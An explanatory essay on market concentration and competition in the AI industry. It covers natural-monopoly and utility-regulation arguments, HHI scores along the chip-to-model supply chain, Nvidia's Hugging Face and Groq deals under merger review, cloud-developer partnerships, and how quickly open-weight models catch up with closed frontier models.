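A market can be a natural monopoly even when firms compete fiercely. In what economists call Bertrand competition, two firms selling identical products keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. At that price, neither firm recovers any of its fixed cost, F. Korinek and Vipra thought that AI prices in 2024 were close to this point. A price war may be an early stage of monopoly, in which every firm accepts losses because it hopes to outlast the others.

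Firms can escape this trap if their products differ. A customer who prefers Claude for programming may pay more for it even when Gemini is cheaper, and some customers will pay for both. The conflicting rankings suggest that the products do differ.

Goldstein and Salib cite both low prices and varied products as evidence against monopoly, but prices will be lower when models are more interchangeable, and lower prices make it harder for several developers to pay for research. Whether several can last depends on how much each earns above its running costs and how much its next model will cost. When Goldstein and Salib wrote in early 2026, frontier companies were still making losses, which investors were covering. The evidence fits Sutton's picture of a few firms with rising development costs better than it fits a market heading for a single supplier, though a sharp fall in investment would test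 that judgement.

### Utility regulation or open entry

Competition is a poor remedy for a true natural monopoly. Firms waste money by duplicating the fixed cost F, and once all but one have failed, the survivor can raise its prices. McNish argues that antitrust law offers little help because it punishes anticompetitive conduct, and a natural monopolist can win without any. Governments have often let one company supply the market and regulated it as a utility. Typically, a commission limits the company's prices to its costs plus a reasonable return and requires it to serve customers on equal terms.

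Narechania and Sitaraman want to apply several tools from utility law to AI before abuses occur. One is structural separation, which could bar cloud companies from also selling models or applications. They compare this to a 1906 law that stopped American railways from carrying most goods they had a stake in. A milder rule would let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat rivals' products as it treats its own. Regulators would find this harder to enforce, because they would have to monitor prices and service. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest requiring developers to share what their models learn from use, so that no single product gains an unbeatable lead.

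If the market is instead contestable, meaning that the threat of new entrants restrains even a dominant firm, governments should keep entry open. Korinek and Vipra discuss measures such as reviewing mergers, examining exclusive deals for computing power, and agreeing on common API standards so that customers can switch more easily. They saw xAI's rapid rise as a sign that the frontier was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough.

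Calling the market for frontier models "contestable" uses the term more loosely than William Baumol and other economists did in the early 1980s. In their theory, a firm can enter a market and leave without losing its investment, so even a brief rise in prices attracts competitors. An AI developer that fails can sell its chips, but it cannot recover most of what it spent on research and training. New developers can still enter, as xAI did, but the threat of entry will hold prices down less than it would under the conditions Baumol described.

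McNish offers a test for choosing between the two approaches, and applies it to particular assets or services, not whole companies. A government should regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it meets five conditions:

1. It has economies of scale that never run out, or network effects that multi-homing and links between networks do not overcome.
2. Competing versions differ little.
3. The owner can separate it from the rest of the business.
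4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for a long time.
5. Regulation would serve a compelling social purpose.

Whether Google counts as a natural monopoly depends on which asset is tested. Search engines can compete in how they rank and present results, so search as a service probably fails the test. Google's index is a stronger candidate, because it covers about 45 billion web pages to Bing's 7 billion, and one index is otherwise much like another. McNish compares the index to the poles and wires of an electricity network.

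Frontier models have large economies of scale, and regulating them could serve an important social purpose. Separating the models from the applications built on them also seems possible, since developers already sell API access to companies that make their own applications. But models differ in ways that customers notice, and no developer has stayed ahead for long. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023 but had lost it by November 2024. By McNish's test, it is too early to regulate frontier models as utilities.

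Goldstein and Salib would wait to regulate even if the costs did point to a natural monopoly. They argue that a regulator setting standards for a single supplier would have to predict which research will succeed, and leading researchers disagree about that. They add that temporary profits can encourage innovation, as patents do, if other developers soon catch up. Narechania and Sitaraman think waiting is more dangerous because it gives companies time to entrench their economic and political power. They also argue that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate even while the technology changes.

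Crane (2024) expects regulation to replace antitrust but doubts it will look like traditional utility regulation. Governments might regulate an AI's objectives rather than prices, for example by requiring the AI to maximise social welfare and share the gains among the company's stakeholders.

A mistaken decision to regulate can be hard to reverse. Lorries began to erode the railways' cost advantage in the 1920s, but the US Congress did not lift most controls on railways until 1980.

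## How concentrated the AI supply chain is, from chips to models

Several companies can afford to develop a frontier model, but some of the suppliers they depend on have no competitors. Akimitsu used the latest data available in July 2026 to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for most layers of the AI supply chain. Of these layers, chip-making machines and refined metals were the most concentrated, and models were the least, although most of the public debate about competition is about models.

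| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 | Company |
| Cloud | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | Company |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | Company |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one maker) | 4,174 | Company |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Company |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | Company |
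| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | Country |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | Country |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 | Country |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | Country |

Under the US merger guidelines, models and cloud services are moderately concentrated, and every other market in the table is highly concentrated. The table omits AI chips because Akimitsu had only the market leader's share. Nvidia's share of about 86 per cent alone contributes 86² = 7,396 points, so the score for AI chips must be at least that high.

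Several of these scores come mostly from one company's large share. TSMC does 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which contributes 90² = 8,100, and a single competitor doing all the rest would add only 100. Memory has three suppliers, and shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give exactly 4,174.

The data vary in quality. The gallium figures are official US statistics, while those for memory and packaging come from market-research firms. The cloud score uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity.

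Akimitsu's table also mixes two units, counting companies at each stage from models to lithography but countries for metals. The gallium score means that nearly all gallium comes from China, where several companies may compete to sell it. Concentration rises steeply from models to lithography, but the scores for metals measure dependence on one country, which is a different problem from dependence on one company.

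### Many companies, two countries

Akimitsu also groups models by country, which makes them look far more concentrated. Chinese developers' open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers for 33 per cent. Those shares give a concentration score of 66² + 33² = 5,445, almost five times the score by company.

Akimitsu also counted the models each country released, using Epoch AI's database. On this count, the score by company was only about 490 in 2025. The score by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on just 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives a country score of about 4,000. The two countries dominate, but it is too early to say that their dominance grew in 2026.

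Another weakness of counting releases is that a model hardly anyone uses counts as much as one with millions of users. A list of 164 models in one year must also include many that were not among the most capable.

A company outside these two countries can get American developers to compete on price, but a single American export rule could cut it off from all of them.

### What the usage figures leave out

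The score of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026, when the largest developer had 19 per cent of use and every other developer had less than 16 per cent. Akimitsu describes the data as a stand-in from a single platform, but does not estimate how much including direct use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would change the score.

The OpenRouter figures probably make the market look less concentrated than it is. OpenRouter's main attraction is that it makes switching between models easy, so someone who pays for one chat subscription and never tries another is less likely to use it.

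OpenRouter also counts tokens rather than revenue, which gives cheap models more weight. If one developer sells 80 million tokens at $1 per million and another sells 20 million at $15 per million, the first has 80 per cent of the tokens but only 21 per cent of the revenue. The HHI is about the same, at 6,800 by tokens and 6,700 by revenue, but a different developer leads on each measure. China's large share of tokens on OpenRouter may therefore be a much smaller share of spending.

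The score for the whole market is probably higher when measured by revenue. OpenAI's 39 per cent share of generative AI revenue in 2023 contributes 1,521 points by itself. If Anthropic's annualised revenue was $20 billion in March 2026, when OpenAI's had passed $25 billion, those two companies alone would put the score above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned at least about $30 billion. The market was therefore probably highly concentrated by revenue, though Google's share is hard to measure because the company includes Gemini in products such as search and office software.

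Counting users has other problems. Someone who uses three chat assistants in a week may be counted by all three developers. It also gives a person who asks one question the same weight as a programmer who runs agents all day. In late 2024, OpenAI's large lead in users would have made the market look more concentrated than a count of capable models would.

How concentrated the market is also depends on which models a buyer would accept as substitutes. If a company rules out Chinese developers, an American developer with 10 per cent of all use on OpenRouter has about 30 per cent of the use that remains, and its contribution to the HHI rises from 100 points to about 900. A translator, on the other hand, may find a dozen models good enough.

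Economists have met the same difficulty elsewhere. Akimitsu cites research that found concentration in American product markets rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. Another study, which defined product markets as narrowly as competition authorities do, found that the median concentration score fell between 1994 and 2019.

### Counting relationships instead of sales

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record which companies depend on each other, which market shares do not show. They started with 36 model developers and ran automated Google searches for each month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, financed, owned or worked with whom from the resulting news articles, press releases and company blogs. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or roughly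 4,500 if those that rarely appear are excluded.

In such a network, concentration can rise even as more companies join. Suppose ten companies buy chips, five from supplier A and five from supplier B. Each supplier has half the links, so the HHI is 5,000. If ten newcomers all choose A, then A has 15 of the 20 links and the HHI rises to 6,250. A growing number of AI start-ups is therefore poor evidence that the industry as a whole is becoming less concentrated.

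The map can also reveal loops, such as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Cen and colleagues note that some loops are healthy, while others may inflate the companies' market value.

However, public documents omit private deals, and the searches found the most about large model developers because they started with those companies. Counting links also gives a small trial the same weight as a contract worth billions, unless the map includes the value of each deal. The map is better for finding possible chokepoints than for measuring how much power they give their owners.

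### How foreclosure works

Foreclosure, or shutting out rivals through control of a chokepoint, is a threat only if three things are true:

1. The supplier must be *able* to harm its rivals, because they need its product and cannot easily replace it.
2. It must have an *incentive*, because it would gain more from the rivals' lost customers than it would lose in sales to those rivals.
3. The result must harm *competition*, for example by raising prices or reducing choice for customers.

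The incentive depends on where the supplier makes its profit. Suppose it earns u on each unit of an input it sells to a rival, and an additional v when it makes the final sale itself. If it stops supplying the rival, a fraction d of the rival's customers switch to the supplier and the rest go elsewhere. Refusing to supply the rival then pays if:

d(u + v) > u

More than two thirds of the customers would have to switch if u is $40 and v is $20, but only about one in forty if u is $1 and v is $40. The risk is therefore greatest when a supplier earns little from the input but can use it to steer customers towards a much more profitable product.

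During a shortage, a supplier can refuse to sell to a rival at almost no cost, because other buyers are waiting. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, raised this concern in a submission on one of Nvidia's acquisitions. Nvidia's chips were reportedly booked up for the next year, and ARTICLE 19 argued that the company could decide who received them and on what terms. Nvidia's customers included the largest cloud companies, which were designing competing chips, and smaller ones such as CoreWeave.

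A supplier can put a rival at a disadvantage without refusing to supply it, by delivering late, charging more or giving the rival's engineers less help. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who gives the example of a dominant cloud company that favours its own AI products through lower prices or better access to compute.

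Customers can also benefit when one company owns both the input and the final product, because two separate monopolists would each add a profit margin. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and customers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each $1 added to the price. A single company would charge $50 and sell 50 units. If one monopolist supplies another, the supplier charges $50, the second company charges customers $75, and only 25 units are sold. A merger between the two would lower the price and raise their joint profit. Competition authorities have to weigh this benefit against the risk of foreclosure.

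### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. According to Telecompaper's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for USD 12.9 billion*, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and more than 200,000 companies use it to find and adapt AI. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

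The merger would barely change any HHI, because Hugging Face does not sell chips. The fear is that Nvidia would use Hugging Face to protect its position in chips. It could make new models work on its own chips first, or give developers less help with competitors' chips. Developers who then built their products with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, would find it harder to switch chip suppliers later.

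Foreclosure through Hugging Face would cost Nvidia little. The site's annual revenue is about $150 million, tiny beside Nvidia's chip sales, so a few users switching to Nvidia's chips could make up for others leaving the site. The price is also about 86 times that revenue, which suggests Nvidia expects the site either to grow a great deal or to help its other businesses.

Nvidia's ability to shut out rivals is less certain, because a developer can publish the same model on a website other than Hugging Face. Users would still have to find it there, and many companies have built their work around Hugging Face's tools, but moving a model is far easier than replacing an ASML machine. Nvidia also sells more chips when more people use open models, so it has a reason to keep Hugging Face popular.

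Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be the central issue in the merger reviews. An authority could easily spot a ban on a competitor's chips. It would have more trouble proving that Nvidia's engineers had fixed a fault on Nvidia's chips in a day but left the same fault on a competitor's chips for a month.

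The US Justice Department is asking whether the $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and let it harm rivals, according to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department declined to comment. Its wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, covers the company's investments and whether it pressured chip buyers.

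In Europe, ten civil society organisations have asked competition authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. They fear that Europe would replace its dependence on other companies' models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) instead raised the possibility that more money for open models would help European companies that do not want to rely on closed American ones. It also noted that Hugging Face has French founders and employees in Paris.

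### Deals that merger review can miss

The European Commission may not have the power to review the Hugging Face purchase. EU rules normally require at least two of the merging companies to each have more than €250 million in EU-wide turnover, and Hugging Face's worldwide turnover is lower than that. Because Hugging Face gives most of its service away, its turnover is a poor measure of its importance.

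The Commission faced this problem in 2024, when Nvidia paid $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out work among AI chips. Run:ai had almost no revenue. Italy's competition authority used a "call-in" power, which lets it examine a deal below the usual thresholds if it sees a risk to competition. It then referred the deal to the Commission under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation. The Commission approved the purchase, but Nvidia went to court to challenge the Commission's right to review it.

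Nvidia relies partly on a September 2024 judgment about the American gene-sequencing company Illumina, in which the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer a merger to the Commission if they had no power to review it themselves. The Commission then turned to countries with call-in powers, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. Nvidia argues that Italy's powers are too loosely defined and discretionary to support a referral, according to the official case notice in EUR-Lex. The EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026 and was due to rule on 16 December.

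If Nvidia wins, countries with call-in powers could still review such deals themselves. Nine EU countries had these powers in June 2026 and twelve more were expected to get them, according to *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026). Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority warned that several countries might then review the same deal at different times. He said almost every country except Italy had used the powers only once so far.

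The EU also planned to finish new merger guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. But guidelines explain how the Commission assesses mergers and cannot give it authority to review those outside its legal jurisdiction.

Companies can also get much of the benefit of a merger without buying another company. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a competing chip designer, and hired its top executives. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) called the deal a takeover that could strengthen Nvidia's dominance. By September 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

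Some critics call such deals "reverse acqui-hires", because the buyer hires a company's people but doesn't take over the company. In a letter to the competition agencies, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal also cited Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, whose founder moved to Meta, and Google's $2.4 billion deal for the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. A company that loses its founders and best engineers may continue to exist but no longer be able to compete.

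### Cloud companies and model developers

Developers need more computing power than they can easily pay for, and cloud companies have both computing power and money. In January 2025, the FTC's staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested billions of dollars, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. Some investors also received a share of revenue or a right to be consulted on important decisions.

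The FTC staff saw three risks. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a developer to switch cloud companies, and give the investors confidential information about developers whose models compete with their own. The study did not find that anyone had broken the law, because its purpose was to gather information.

The partnerships have since become less exclusive. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few days later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. In November, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

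These deals reduce the risk of a developer being locked into one cloud company, because OpenAI and Anthropic can now move some of their work between providers. But they tie the rivals to the same suppliers. Microsoft has a stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic, sells computing capacity to both, and makes its own AI products. A new developer without such a partner has to compete with all of them for the same chips and data centres.

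A cloud company's investment in a developer can also come back to it as sales. If it invests $10 billion and the developer spends $8 billion of that on the company's cloud, the company records $8 billion in sales that it paid for itself. The developer still gets useful computing power, but those sales are weak evidence of demand from customers the company hasn't funded.

### Which layers competition law can reach

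Akimitsu concludes that antitrust can reach models and cloud services but not the more concentrated layers, because those are foreign or state-controlled. This is too broad for chips, since competition authorities can and do investigate foreign companies that do business in their territory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* that a French investigation of Nvidia was almost complete by July 2026. Bologa reports that the FTC is investigating Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs and has begun to compete with its customers in data-centre chips.

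Competition authorities would struggle to remedy the market power of ASML and TSMC. They could act if ASML unfairly favoured some customers, but they could not order a second company to make extreme-ultraviolet machines. Merger control could stop ASML from buying a competitor, but none exists yet.

Competition authorities have even less power over the supply of refined metals. China required licences for gallium exports from 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and another country's competition authority cannot overrule these government decisions.

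Such a ban is dangerous mainly because a chipmaker that cannot get gallium cannot make chips that need it. A rise in gallium's price would matter much less. Akimitsu uses a standard result in economics that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ per cent. If gallium made up 0.01 per cent of a chip's cost, for example, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 0.1 per cent to the cost of the chip.

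Governments can reduce this dependence by paying for new refineries, because geology is rarely the obstacle. China has about 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves and 1.3 per cent of its cobalt reserves, but processes 93 per cent of the graphite and refines 79 per cent of the cobalt. Existing aluminium and zinc plants could recover about five times as much gallium as the world now produces, according to research that Akimitsu cites.

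Private companies have had little reason to build this capacity on their own. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared, and a new producer would face the same risk. Akimitsu suggests that governments guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output, so investors will pay for a refinery even though Chinese competitors could cut their prices.

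## Whether rivals can catch up with a leading developer

Model developers have repeatedly matched each other's best work within months, whereas no company has yet copied ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. As long as rivals can catch up this quickly, a leading developer's power over prices and access is temporary. Some people expect rivals to stop catching up once AI does much of AI research, because a developer with a slight lead could then pull away.

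### Leads in time, capability and market share

A lead in time is how long ago the leader had the capabilities its rival has now. A lead in capability is the difference between what the two developers' best models can do today, and a lead in market share is the difference between their shares of sales or use.

In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 with the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. The closed models' lead was therefore 3.4 months in time and nine points in capability. A nine-point gap may not be noticeable when summarising emails, but it may mean that only the better model can find a fault in a chip design.

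Market share can lag well behind capability. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports an estimate by Dax Raad, a co-founder of the software company OpenCode, that one rack of Nvidia servers costing $6 million to $7 million could have handled nearly all the requests that reached DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter on 27 October 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the market, but one rack is still very little computing power for such a well-known developer.

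### How rivals catch up

Developers can learn from a competitor most easily by reading its published research. Even when a competitor releases a product without explaining it, they learn that something is possible. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in 2024 showed other developers that longer reasoning produced better answers. DeepSeek then published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and a paper describing how it had trained the model.

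Papers rarely describe failed experiments, but engineers remember them and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms make it cheaper to repeat what a leader has done. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the computation and scored higher on Epoch's index, 133 to 126. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it with perhaps a tenth of the computation, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computation speculative.

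Part of that saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The imitator sends many questions and tasks to the stronger model, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. It doesn't have to discover how to solve the problems, because the answers already contain solutions. Developers usually forbid distillation in their terms of service, and some hide the model's intermediate reasoning so an imitator sees only a summary and the final answer. But an imitator can spread its requests over many accounts, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary use.

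Open weights save a newcomer even more work, since it can download a finished model and train it further. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by Hugging Face. A newcomer that starts from open weights can match the best published model on its first day, but it needs its own research and computing power to surpass that model.

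### How far behind the open-weight models are

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by taking its score on an index and finding when a proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points.

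The measured lag depends on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day. If a new open-weight model appeared every 60 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 124 days between releases and then drop back, averaging 94 days.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging the lag across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gave four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model unless the older model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When it required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

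These figures are also a reasonable estimate of how far behind Chinese developers were in early 2026, because their best models were mostly open-weight. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba sold only through an API, scored slightly lower on Epoch's index than the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

Government testers have found similar lags. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In computer security, it rated GLM-5.2 equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, reached the same conclusion for short security tasks, but found GLM-5.2 only as good as a model from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated computer networks. AISI estimated the lag in computer security at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.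 In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in computer security.

Open-weight models do worse when test questions are secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its main index so that 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights. 杨 (2026) noted in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the best score among models people could already download was 32, below Claude Haiku 5.5's 36.

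Sridhar Ramaswamy, the chief executive of the data company Snowflake, asked whether open-weight models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked, which would have let developers train for the questions. Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, told reporters that the old ranking had overrated them. But Artificial Analysis had also given more weight to long tasks and scientific work, so the secrecy of the new tests may explain only part of the change.

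A separate comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, had similar results. It found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on nine public ones. Three months is therefore probably too low an estimate for difficult, unfamiliar work. Six months or more better fits the private benchmarks and most of the security results.

Past trends have been a poor guide to when the lag might disappear. In mid-2026, the AI company Doubleword extended a straight line through results on one benchmark and found that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) warned that one benchmark could mislead, then examined eighteen. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

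### DeepSeek's R1 and what followed

Open-weight models were once much further behind. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, scored models from each period relative to the best results of the time. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had 94.1 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 95.5.

A month later, DeepSeek released R1. It was 130 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, but it was far cheaper to use than o1 and came from a company little known outside the industry. Investors had assumed that only a handful of American companies could build such models, and that those companies would need ever more chips. American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

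Whether open-weight models have come closer since then depends on the measure. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell to 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in the comparison of seventeen private and public benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

Catching up has also required bigger models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the results probably overstate its model's ability.

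Chinese developers can now keep up with American ones even when DeepSeek is not the best among them. Gul contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns in the lead. An American leader that outpaces one Chinese developer still faces competition from the others, and open weights let each Chinese developer build on the others' best models.

### If AI speeds up AI research

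So far, rivals have followed leaders whose progress depended mainly on human researchers. But if each model speeds up work on the next, which Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop, a lead of a few months could become one that nobody can close.

Suppose capability could be measured on a scale where doubling had a clear meaning, and that it doubled every six months. A rival six months behind would stay six months behind, with half the leader's capability, even as both improved.

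Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the last: six months, then three, then one and a half. The leader completes its doublings at months 6, 9 and 10.5. A rival that follows the same path six months later completes its first at month 12. The rival is one doubling behind at month 6 and three behind at month 10.5, although it is still following six months later.

A steady lag in months is therefore weak evidence that rivals are keeping pace with the leader. Someone who applied Raschka's method to this imaginary race would find a six-month lag every time. The gap in capability is a better warning sign, if the scale used to measure it is reliable.

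The conclusion also assumes that the leader's models don't help the rival. If the leader sells each model as soon as it is finished, the rival can use it for research too. Both would then double at the same pace from month 6.

| Month | Leader's completed doublings | Rival using only its own models | Rival using the leader's models from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
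| 10.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

If the rival can use the leader's models, it stays one doubling behind, but its lag shrinks from six months to three and then to one and a half. Faster research widens the lead only if only the leader benefits from it.

The accelerating pattern cannot continue for long. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader would have to complete infinitely many doublings within a year. Long before that, it would run short of chips or electricity, or have to wait for experiments to finish. If the same limits apply to everyone, the rival reaches them about six months later. The lead would then be temporary, unless the leader used those months to gain a lasting advantage, such as by buying up scarce chips or turning its lead into political power.

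Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

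By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors.

Both statements can be true. The interview came weeks later, after Google had released more models, so the effect may have grown. AI could also be doing a large share of the work while each improvement becomes harder to find, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. Neither statement shows that equal gains are taking less and less time, which the compounding argument requires. Regularly publishing scores on a fixed internal scale, including those of unreleased models, would test the argument much better.

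### Keeping the strongest models private

If a developer does not release a model, rivals cannot train on its answers, use it to write research code, or study what it does well. They may still learn how the developer built it from published papers and former employees.

An imitator that depends on a model's outputs has to wait for its release, so any time the developer keeps the model to itself adds to the imitator's delay. If a developer holds a model back for three months and imitators need four months after release to match it, they are seven months behind, but a study that dates models from their release would report a lag of four months. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate may be too low because closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

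Withholding a model hurts imitators less when several developers are close to the frontier. If Anthropic kept its best model private but OpenAI sold one that was almost as good, an imitator would use OpenAI's. Cutting imitators off from frontier models would require all the leaders to hold back at about the same time. This could happen without an agreement if they shared safety concerns or if governments limited releases.

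Holding a model back is also expensive, because the developer gives up revenue that would help pay for the next model and may lose customers to a competitor. It can recover some of the money by training a smaller model on the private model's outputs and selling that. Imitators would then be learning from the weaker model, while the developer went on using the stronger one for research.

### Four possible markets

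Even if rivals keep catching up, someone other than a model developer may make the profits. In December 2026, Gahntz set out four possible futures for the AI market. They differ in whether models become commoditised, meaning so interchangeable that buyers choose mainly by price, and in how much capital a competitive model requires.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who gains most | Evidence that would point to it |
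|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Application developers | Newcomers keep matching the best models, and prices fall close to running costs |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A great deal | Owners of infrastructure | Prices converge while the number of developers shrinks |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Little | Companies with valuable data about one industry | Specialised models stay ahead of general ones in their own fields |
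| Big AI | No | A great deal | The largest developers and their backers | Customers keep paying much more for the best model |

The market for generic AI would resemble the market for a medicine after its patent expires. Many companies can make an equivalent medicine, so a hospital that dislikes one supplier's terms can go to another. AI developers would struggle to recover their research costs, but application makers would pay less for their main input.

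In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. A Fortune (2026) article on AI spending similarly argues that if models become commodities, the advantage moves to the companies with the most money to invest. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have spent $1.1 trillion on AI infrastructure since 2023 and planned to spend another $745 billion in 2026.

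In the Specialized Frontiers scenario, rivals have no single leader to catch. General-purpose models are largely interchangeable, but a company with years of private data from, say, factory machines can build the best model for running factories. Gahntz considers this the best scenario for Europe, which has many industrial companies and few frontier developers.

In the Big AI scenario, each generation of models needs more computing power, private data and money than the last, and customers notice the difference between generations. According to Gahntz, only this scenario would justify investors' very high valuations of the frontier developers. The developers' prospects are much weaker in the other three scenarios.

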